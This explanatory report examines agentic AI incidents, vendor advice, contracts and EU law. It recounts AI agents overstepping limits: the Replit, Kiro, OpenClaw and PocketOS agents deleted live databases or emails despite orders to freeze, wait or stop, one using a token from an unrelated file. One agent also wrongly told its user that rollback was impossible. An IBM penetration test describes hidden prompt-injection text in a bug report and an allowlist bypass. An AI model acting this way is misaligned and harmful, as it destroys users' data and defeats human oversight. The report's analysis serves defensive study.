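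Insurers might eventually have better data, because they record what they pay for. But a July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in "silent" cover within conventional policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). If that figure is roughly right, an insurer could pay for a lost customer database without recording that an agent had deleted it. Some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as part of a campaign to sell new products, and AIUC does sell one.

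## Failures at customers, and how far the advice was followed

Nobody has good statistics on how often agents fail at the companies that use them, so the most detailed evidence comes from individual failures that customers or employees made public. Four of these, between July 2025 and April 2026, are documented well enough to compare. In each, an agent destroyed something that its credentials allowed it to destroy. These cases can show how safety advice fails, but they aren't a representative sample for estimating how often it fails, because failures that a company quietly fixes by restoring a backup don't make the news.

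### Replit's shared database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions, so its customers include people who can't program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the live production database, which according to SaaStr held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it on X.

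At that time, a Replit app used one database for both testing and live data, so the agent could change real records during ordinary development work. It ran the destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had repeated this in eleven all-caps warnings. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were his only protection.

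Replit's advice hardly addressed this danger. In May, Replit (2025) had introduced a security scan and pointed users to a checklist of good practice, and in a blog post that spring it had described its apps as "secure, by default". This guidance dealt mainly with flaws in the software that the agent wrote, and a customer could have fixed all of them and still lost the database. Some users had worked out by January that they could set up a second database with an outside provider, but a newcomer had little reason to look for this option. In its account, SaaStr asks whether the shared database was "our fault" and answers that it had never imagined such an arrangement.

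After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Replit already had a feature that could return an app's code and data to an earlier state. Neon, which supplied the database technology behind the feature, had explained this before the incident. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it confidently gave Lemkin a wrong answer. A customer in the same position should get recovery instructions from the vendor rather than the agent.

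Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". Within a week the company was testing automatic separation of development and production databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode, in which customers can discuss changes without the agent making them. On 1 August it gave the agent access to the documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart. SaaStr welcomed these changes but pointed out that planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent resumes making changes.

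The separation probably did more than any advice could have. New apps don't have a shared database, so customers no longer have to know that one is dangerous.

### Amazon's engineers and Kiro

In December 2025, Amazon was both vendor and customer when AWS engineers used its coding agent, Kiro, on the system behind AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending. According to Gizmodo, several anonymous employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, working autonomously, ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The service was down for 13 hours in one part of mainland China.

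Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and not AI. It called the event extremely limited and said that no customer had asked about it, but did not say whether Kiro had deleted the environment. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, so Kiro presumably had the same access as the engineer.

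Amazon's advice was good, but its own staff seem not to have followed it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. In its scoping matrix, published a month before the outage, AWS also advised customers to start with agents that wait for approval and to grant extra permissions only while a task needs them. But a senior AWS employee quoted in OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* said that "the engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

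Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. This is true of the permissions, since a narrower role would have stopped a careless engineer as well as Kiro. But the role only made the deletion possible. If the employees are right, the agent chose deletion as the way to fix a fault in a live system, so Amazon's description of the AI's involvement as a "coincidence" is hard to accept. The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for mistakes with or without them.

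The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", as quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. Both statements can be true if the second event happened but didn't affect a service that AWS customers use, which is roughly what Amazon had said at first.

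Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This is a sensible control because a colleague who understands the system has to agree before anyone gets access, and requests are rare enough for the colleague to give each one some attention. It also applies whether the engineer or the agent makes the mistake.

### OpenClaw and the forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a Mac mini at home. She told it to look through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

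Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (23 February 2026) reports "hundreds". The AI Incident Database says only that the agent "tried to delete" them. Yue herself wrote of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox", so there is little doubt that it deleted some emails, but the exact number is less certain.

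Yue said her real inbox was too big, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the harness summarizes the earlier part. This step, called compaction, apparently dropped her instruction to wait. Claude Code can lose instructions in the same way.

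It is unclear what OpenClaw's own documentation said about inboxes at the time, but Yue had followed other vendors' general advice fairly well. She had tried the agent for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox without problems. She had also asked it to confirm before any action, deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its configuration files, and was watching the agent as it worked.

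The trial did not reveal the problem, presumably because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. OpenAI's advice to test an agent in conditions as close as possible to real use covers this in principle, but few people would guess that the number of emails mattered. The mistake was giving the agent permission to delete emails when it only needed to read them to make suggestions. A read-only connection would have protected the inbox no matter what the agent forgot.

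Meta, Yue's employer, had published its Rule of Two four months earlier. An agent that reads strangers' emails, has access to private ones and can delete them has all three of the properties Meta warns about, so under the rule it needs supervision. Yue did supervise her agent, but she had no working way to stop it from where she was. The NCSC later advised organisations to be able to intervene as well as monitor, and this case shows why monitoring alone is of little use.

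No company sold Yue the agent, so there was no vendor to apologise or dispute her account. She wrote that "nothing humbles you" like the episode, and admitted that she might have missed an instruction in the files. Fortune (2026) described her as having been "caught out". It's unclear whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything as a result.

### PocketOS and a token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential didn't work. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

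To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and deleting it also erased its backups. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, but the rental firms no longer had any record of their bookings.

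Railway recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Many accounts of the case leave this out and end with three months of bookings lost, because the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later still hadn't heard whether recovery was possible.

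**What the agent could reach.** Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete any volume in the account. Crane says that Railway offered nothing narrower. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens limited to a workspace or a project, which supports Abdelwahab. But those limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production system, one of these narrower tokens might still have been able to delete the production volume.

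In October 2025 Cursor recommended that users review every command before the agent ran it, and didn't recommend its "Run Everything" mode. By default it asked for approval of each terminal command. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had changed that setting, but either it had, against Cursor's advice, or somebody must have approved the deletion. In either case, his claim that the set-up was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do" seems too strong.

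He had followed some of the advice, though, by paying for the best model on offer and writing safety rules into the project. Cursor also promoted "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from damaging production systems. A customer who had read about those guardrails but not the separate security page would reasonably have expected more protection than that page promised.

Railway had published the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", but it was in a list of caveats near the end of the *Backups* page, where Crane was unlikely to see it. A user called tlonny had asked on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, whether backups could be kept when a volume was wiped, and another user replied that it didn't seem possible.

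Crane blamed the deletion on failures by Cursor and Railway and on the backup design, and left the question of the model's responsibility for later. He also contacted lawyers. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but admitted that the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

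News coverage emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is good evidence that the model had received the rules, but it doesn't reliably explain why the model broke them, because the model produced the explanation afterwards, when Crane asked for one.

Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, says that "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database." Curl is the ordinary command that the agent used. Railway also delays the deletion of backups, and its later documentation tells customers that these backups don't protect against deleting the volume.

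With the delay, Crane would not have lost his weekend. The delay protects a company less well if it runs agents unattended. If the billing agent deleted a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody checked until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours would have passed.

Cursor's advice also became firmer. By May, its *Agent Security* told users never to use "Run Everything", though it is not clear that PocketOS was the reason. In August, Cursor's default settings still let the agent read files outside the project without asking, so it could read a token left in an unrelated file unless the user changed the setting.

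Later cases look similar, but less is known about them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one in July and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code deleted that many of a developer's files in September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to mishandled junctions, which are links that make a folder in one place appear in another.

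### Ignored, insufficient or hard to find

Advice can fail because the customer ignored it, followed it but found it wasn't enough, or never had a fair chance to see it. Only the Kiro outage clearly fits just one of these categories.

| Incident | Ignored | Followed but insufficient | Missing or hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | | Repeated orders not to change anything | That test and live data shared one database |
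| Kiro | Approval of each action; narrow permissions | | |
| OpenClaw | Minimum access | A trial on a test inbox; an order to wait for confirmation | Possibly the risk of compaction |
| PocketOS | Possibly approval of each command | Written safety rules; a leading model | The reach of the token; backups stored with the data |

The clearest pattern is in the middle column. Lemkin, Yue and Crane had all told their agents in writing not to do this kind of thing, and the agents did it anyway. Such instructions may still prevent many accidents, but people rarely publicize the cases where an agent follows them. Anthropic found that they helped Mythos Preview a great deal in tests. But OpenAI's statement that better prompts are the "best way" to stop an agent deleting things by mistake looks wrong for anything a customer can't risk losing.

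Least privilege would have prevented or limited the damage in all four cases, so the advice that vendors and governments agree on most is also the advice these incidents support best. But a customer can only withhold access that it knows the agent has. Lemkin didn't know that the agent's database was the live one, and Crane didn't know what his token could do, so urging them more strongly to grant minimum access would not have helped either of them much.

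This weakens one of the vendors' better arguments, that customers should make these choices because they know their own systems. The company that built a system knows some things about it that the customer renting it does not. PocketOS knew which records its customers needed on a Saturday morning, which no vendor could have told it. But it had to rely on Railway to find out whether its own data still existed, and Railway took more than a day to answer.

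The Kiro incident supports the opposite view. The engineers worked for the company that made the agent and wrote the advice, and the product asked for approval by default. If they still gave the agent more access than it needed and let it work alone, vendors can fairly say that no amount of documentation or careful defaults will protect people who are in a hurry. Anthropic's usage data suggests that these engineers are not unusual, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

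The most useful changes after these incidents were a separate database, a delay before deletion and a second person's signature. Each protects customers who ignore the documentation as well as those who never find it. None of them would help with an email that an agent has already sent, so somebody still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do.

### How companies that build agents handle the risks

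Four stories can't show how companies normally behave. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team and with some experience of dealing with an agent's risks. Many worked on agents for customer support or IT. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, then chose one their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls against each.

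The developers knew about the kinds of failure that hit Replit and PocketOS. Nineteen of the 35 mentioned inaccurate models, often because errors build up over many steps. Ten mentioned attacks on, or damage to, the systems an agent connects to, and one said the security team had caught an agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which would have wiped the machine. Eight worried that agents might break the rules developers had given them. Developers typically wrote these rules into the prompt, and one said such constraints were "not really constraints".

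Teams didn't always fix the risks they knew about. Lee and colleagues found that developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption by users or a client's requirements. They were more reluctant to add safeguards that would delay a release, make the product less valuable or fall outside what they saw as their job. Such developers might therefore be more likely to add a safeguard against deleting a client's records, a loss the client would notice, than one against a rare failure that no client has asked about.

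Developers added human approval and limited what agents could do and access, but these controls inherently made the product less of an agent. Developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether the controls worked. One developer treated 80% as the minimum performance for an IT agent, below which it would be "actively harming your system".

The interviewees all worked at one large company with an AI ethics board, and all of them had already worked on the problem. Developers at a ten-person company probably do less about it. The counts show how many interviewees raised a subject, not how often anything went wrong. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, though they developed the themes with colleagues outside the company.

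In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues, also at IBM, ran two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on proprietary agents. The first was on an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposes fixes. A developer starts it by adding a tag to a report, and the team that built it argued that anyone who adds the tag consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent".

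The testers showed the flaw in that argument by hiding instructions in a report. The assistant read the hidden text, but it didn't appear on the page the developer saw, so even a careful developer could approve an attack without any sign of it. Approval fatigue wasn't the cause, because a person reading their first request of the day would have missed the instructions too.

The team had also limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but the testers got around this because some ordinary commands can start others. From there they reached the machine the assistant ran on, which had access to stored copies of other users' code. The developers had trusted their existing cloud set-up, which had been safe enough for programs that do only what their authors wrote. In the second test, on a platform for building agents, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran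 it anyway.

Two products are too few to represent the whole industry, and access to the first assistant's source code helped the testers, though they say a determined attacker could have managed without it. IBM also sells security products. But other vendors, including Cursor, give the same warning about lists of approved commands, and Cursor calls its own list "best-effort". Some users still miss the warning. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that under one setting the list blocked nothing inside the project, and that he hadn't realised the agent could run commands on all his files.

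Surveys could cover far more companies than either study, but many come from firms that sell security products and benefit when buyers are worried. Even an impartial survey mostly records what managers believe. On 23 April, for example, PocketOS could have answered in good faith that it used a leading model, had written safety rules for its agent and kept backups. More useful questions would have been what each token on its engineers' computers could delete and when the company had last restored its data from a backup.

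## Terms of service for coding agents

PocketOS's founder, Crane, contacted lawyers after an agent deleted the company's production data. What a customer in that position can recover from a vendor depends first on the contract, and small firms usually accept the vendor's standard terms.

Terms of service for coding agents are similar across vendors. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Vendors generally give customers the rights to the output, including any code, but hold them responsible for checking it and for the consequences of using it. OpenAI, for example, tells users that they own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

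Replit's terms date from August 2025, shortly after its chief executive accepted the blame for the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. Under the terms, however, Replit accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content on its service, and users must compensate the company for any loss their use of the platform causes it.

Treude considers this arrangement coherent for a tool that suggests code to a programmer, who then decides whether to use it. It fits agents less well, because the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the product. A company that lets an agent work all night is as responsible for the result as a developer who accepts one suggested line. Vendors rarely mention these obligations in the product, so a developer may see them only when creating an account.

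### Liability caps and indemnities

A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses when a third party makes a claim against them.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude compensation for lost data and lost profits. If the billing company pays Anthropic $500 a month and its agent destroys records that cost $80,000 to rebuild, the company could recover at most $6,000, and quite possibly nothing.

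Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that Claude's output infringes someone's intellectual property, and its liability cap doesn't apply to this promise. The promise excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's own changes, or from combining the output with technology that Anthropic didn't supply. Most code that an agent writes ends up inside a larger program, so the scope of these exclusions is open to dispute. The terms contain no similar promise for claims that arise when an agent deletes records or emails the wrong person.

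In return, if an outsider sues Anthropic over a use that violated Anthropic's Usage Policy, the customer generally has to cover the judgment, with no cap on the amount. If the billing company cut people's credit lines on Claude's recommendation without the human review that the policy requires, and one of those people sued Anthropic and won, the company would probably owe the full amount. A customer that ignores the review requirement therefore risks far more than Anthropic does when Claude makes a mistake.

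Anthropic's business terms define outputs as responses to the customer's inputs and have no clause on an agent's actions, though they incorporate separate terms for particular services. By contrast, Treude points out that Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" to include manipulating software and interacting with systems, and that users bear the risk of those actions. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that also requires consumers to indemnify Anthropic for claims involving those actions.

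OpenAI gives its business customers broadly similar protection. It covers some intellectual property claims, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary, a customer can recover at most the past 12 months' fees. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, presumably including an agent's.

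OpenAI added terms for autonomous agents on 30 September, the day after it launched Dots. ConductAtlas reports that the terms make users liable for transactions agents make on their behalf. OpenAI's 2023 white paper had left open who should pay when an agent buys a plane ticket the user didn't want, but the new terms appear to make the user responsible.

Individuals and small firms can expect even less compensation from some coding tool vendors. Cursor's *Terms of Service* cap the company's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a developer who pays $40 a month could recover no more than $240. GitHub's *Terms of Service* exclude liability for lost data and lost profits.

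| Contract | Limit on what the vendor owes | Who covers claims by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees; nothing for lost data | Anthropic, for intellectual property; the customer, for its inputs and breaches of policy |
| Anthropic, consumer | The greater of what the user paid and $100 | The user, including for the agent's actions |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees | OpenAI, for intellectual property, with exceptions |
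| Cursor, standard | The greater of six months' fees and $100 | The user, for misuse, breaches and infringing inputs |
| GitHub, standard | Nothing for lost data, lost profits or indirect damage | The user, for claims arising from use of the service |

Large customers may have better terms. A company that has signed a master agreement with Cursor is covered by that agreement instead of Cursor's standard terms. Under GitHub's *Customer Terms*, a company that buys GitHub through Microsoft is covered by its Microsoft agreement.

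### Contracts compared with documentation

Treude looked only at the contracts, but *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared contracts with vendors' documentation. Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents (107 of them distinct), including 18 policy documents from seven vendors and the documentation for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

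They divided the life of a code change into nine events, from assigning the task to deploying the result, and asked about five dimensions of accountability:

- authority: who may act;
- execution: who acted, and under whose name;
- verification: who must check the work, and whether the product enforces the check;
- consequence: whether the vendor or the user is responsible for the output;
- record: what evidence remains.

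The contracts help with only one of the five. They make the user responsible for the output as a whole, and none of the 18 policy documents refers to any of the nine events in its software sense. The contracts require customers to check the agent's code, but don't specify whether they must do so before approving, merging or deploying a change.

A second person classified 13 of the safeguards again without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for whether a safeguard forces a check and 0.75 for who performs it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With so few decisions, the true agreement could be much lower. Both disagreements concerned one GitHub rule that the second coder couldn't find in the archive because the page had failed to download. A fresh copy confirmed the rule.

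Their claims about what the documentation leaves out were much less reliable, and later readers refuted five of the eight. For example, the first reading turned up no statement that Claude Code stops unapproved merges, but a later reader found that auto mode by default blocks merging changes that no human has approved.

This matters because one of the study's main findings is also a claim of absence. Farrag and Saber report that no page they collected describes a record showing that the user did the checking the contract requires. They read the relevant pages in full, and the second author went through the vendors' pages again, so this finding is probably sounder than the first eight claims were. They also advise readers to weigh it against that error rate.

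### Cursor's clause and its approval product

Suppose the billing company asks an agent to fix a sign-up form that lets one person open two accounts with the same email address. The agent changes the form to add each new subscription to any existing account with that address. This works for most people, but a mother and daughter who share an email address now share an account, and each can read the other's invoices.

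Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, the customer is responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and bears all the risks of using them. Cursor added the passage on users' risks in June 2025, according to Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025).

Cursor also offers PR Routing & Approval, which handles pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. The company using it sets the approval criteria and the highest level of risk that the product may approve. When an agent opens a pull request, the product scores the risk of the change, considers the company's policy files and any problems other AI reviewers have found, and either approves the change or sends it to a person. The new sign-up form involves only a few lines of code, so the product might well rate it low-risk and approve it. If the company's settings require one approval before a merge, the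 product's approval may be enough to merge the change without anyone reading it.

When the daughter complains, Cursor can point to clause 1.4, which made the company responsible for evaluating the change, even though the company had left the evaluation to Cursor's own product. Farrag and Saber accept that someone who delegates a task can remain responsible for it, but they object that no one can tell from the record whether the company did what the contract required. An approval looks much the same whether a person studied the change or a classifier scored it. GitHub's log can mark an action as an AI agent's, but they found nothing in the pages they collected to show that it would do so when Cursor's product acts through an ordinary account.

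The product is optional. It withholds approval when another AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a human, and Cursor says it doesn't replace a full code review. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot, also off by default.

Clause 1.7 applies to a feature that runs code without manual review. A user who enables it assumes all the risks, including data loss, and must provide safeguards, testing and monitoring. If PocketOS had accepted such a clause and turned on "Run Everything", it would have had little claim against Cursor under the contract.

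The clause is harder to apply to Auto-review, a newer Cursor mode in which a classifier decides whether to allow the agent's riskier actions. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the mode is now the default for new users. A user who never changed the setting has arguably not enabled it, though clause 1.4 would still apply. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, so customers should also check which terms now bind them.

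### GitHub's "Shared Responsibility" clause

In its standard terms, GitHub tells individual users to review, test and validate any output before using it. Its separate terms for businesses that directly license its AI services don't include this instruction. A "Shared Responsibility" clause in those terms makes GitHub responsible for its own commitments in the document and the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent you create".

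The heading recalls cloud providers' shared responsibility models, but those at least list what the provider will secure. GitHub's clause clearly covers a billing agent that a customer builds with GitHub's tools, but it doesn't obviously cover Copilot's own agent, which the customer didn't create. GitHub describes that agent in its documentation as writing code and opening pull requests, but in the contract only as a source of output.

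Farrag and Saber searched GitHub's business documents for 21 terms that could express a duty to check output and found no such duty. Sourcegraph, which sells a competing tool, states this duty explicitly in a business document of 647 words, about two-thirds the length of GitHub's, so GitHub could easily have included one too. GitHub's business customers may still have such a duty under general law or the Microsoft agreements, which the study didn't cover.

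### One change, from task to deployment

The table follows the new sign-up form through Copilot's cloud agent, using the records that Farrag and Saber found in GitHub's documentation.

| Event | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | A manager gives the agent the task | The assignment |
| Plan | The agent writes a plan, which nobody has to approve | The plan, visible in the session |
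| Authorship | The agent writes the code | A signed entry naming the agent as author and the manager as co-author, with a link to the session log |
| Pull request | The agent proposes the change | A draft pull request |
| Checks | By default, someone must click before automated tests run | The test run |
| Review | An engineer looks at the change, or doesn't | A comment, if she submits one |
| Approval | The engineer approves; the manager's approval wouldn't count | A log entry that she submitted a review |
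| Merge | A person adds the change to the shared code | The merge |
| Deployment | Named reviewers approve the release, if the company has set this up | Their approval |

Some of these are real controls. Neither the agent nor the manager who assigned the work can approve it. The company could use the records to reconstruct almost everything that happened to the code.

The records can't show whether anyone thought about families who share an email address. The approval looks the same whether the engineer spent an hour testing the form with two people's details or clicked "approve" after three seconds. The times in the log might reveal a suspiciously quick click, but an hour's delay could just mean that she was doing something else.

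GitHub's audit log doesn't distinguish an approval from a comment, and it keeps entries for only 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed a change. That seems too strong, because GitHub also displays approvals on the pull request, though neither record shows what the approver understood.

Approvals of code changes were weak evidence even before coding agents existed. In a study at Microsoft more than a decade ago, only 14% of reviewers' comments concerned defects. More recently, Peralta and colleagues, whom Farrag and Saber cite, inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the merged ones, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Someone may still have read the pull requests in that last group, since reading one leaves no visible record.

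A required checkbox labelled "I have read this change" would do little good, because a hurried engineer would tick it as quickly as she clicks "approve". A required note describing one case she tested would be harder to fake, and writing it might have led her to think of the mother and daughter.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher M. C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Farrag and Saber see a risk of this with coding agents, where the manager is listed as co-author of code he may never have read and the engineer is named as its approver.

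The contract normally binds the company, not the engineer, so her employer decides whether to blame her. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage suggests that an employer may do so.

The less control a person had, the more unfair it is to blame them. An engineer with one small change to review and a free afternoon has a good chance of catching a problem. If agents instead send her 60 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, she has ten hours of reading to do, and whoever set that workload deserves most of the blame.

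The vendors have a strong case for making the customer responsible. The customer chooses the agent, its access and the approval rules. It also knows things a vendor can't learn from the code, such as how many of its subscribers share an email address. Above all, it can refuse to merge the agent's change. Until someone accepts the change, the old form keeps working and nobody's invoices are exposed. A vendor that charges $40 a month can also hardly insure a database worth millions. Cursor writes in its terms that it wouldn't offer the service without the limits on its liability.

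This is largely convincing when a person reviews each change and has enough time to understand it, but much less so when an agent acts directly. PocketOS, for example, lost its data without first being shown a proposed change it could refuse.

If only the customer has the context to judge a change, a vendor's classifier is poorly equipped to approve it automatically. Cursor lets customers put some of that context into policy files, but a company that thought to write a rule about shared email addresses would probably have told the agent about them already. The company sets the maximum risk level, but Cursor's product determines which changes fall below it, using a method the company can't inspect.

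Vendors also know about approval fatigue, which Gomes and McPeak give as a reason for building Auto-review. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted. Auto-review probably makes Cursor safer to use, but users also evaluate less of what the agent does, while clause 1.4 holds them responsible for evaluating all of it.

It is also not always clear what the customer has chosen. Farrag and Saber found 15 safeguards that force a check before work can continue. Thirteen of them either stay off until the customer turns them on or can be turned off or bypassed. For nine of the 15, Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting because the vendors' pages didn't fully state it. A small company could easily believe that GitHub requires an approval before every merge when nobody has switched that rule on.

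The price of these tools justifies a cap on what vendors owe, but not a cap of $240 when the vendor's own product approved the change. A vendor that sells automatic approval could accept a higher limit for mistakes in those approvals and charge for it. CoSAI's advice to write the provider's accountability into contracts for the most autonomous agents supports this approach. A bank may have the bargaining power to negotiate such terms. The billing company will probably have to accept the standard terms and rely on any legal rights that a contract can't remove.

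## Legal duties of vendors and customers

The billing company's clients never agreed to the vendor's terms, so a liability cap in those terms doesn't stop them from suing the vendor. Legislation can also override a contract or turn a vendor's advice into a legal duty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that companies that provide agents in the EU have to comply with the AI Act as well as data protection law, cybersecurity rules and the revised Product Liability Directive. The United States relies more on older doctrines, such as negligence, which judges apply to new products.

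### Instructions that a customer must follow

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. These roles roughly match vendor and customer. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must write instructions and the deployer must follow them.

*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The provider must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the foreseeable uses or misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the human oversight it needs. Few vendors now publish enough test results to give customers all this information, and Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview would probably be too vague to meet these requirements.

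The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system as instructed, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who watches an agent but isn't allowed to stop it would not meet this requirement. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

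If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could put people at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. People must be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A kill switch might not achieve this if it stopped an agent halfway through merging two accounts.

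Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of this responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. Awareness is also a weak remedy, because a reminder about bias would probably not keep a tired person alert through 50 prompts.

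### Which agents the Act covers

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and models already apply to them, but that the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. An agent can qualify because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself such a product. It can also qualify because it is used in certain areas, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says include recruitment, creditworthiness assessment and education.

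High autonomy alone therefore doesn't make an agent high-risk. A simple program that ranks job applicants may need full instructions and trained overseers, while an agent that could delete a company's database may need neither. Correcting invoices and merging duplicate accounts appear to fall outside the high-risk list, but the billing agent would probably fall within it if it began assessing clients' creditworthiness to decide who could pay by instalments.

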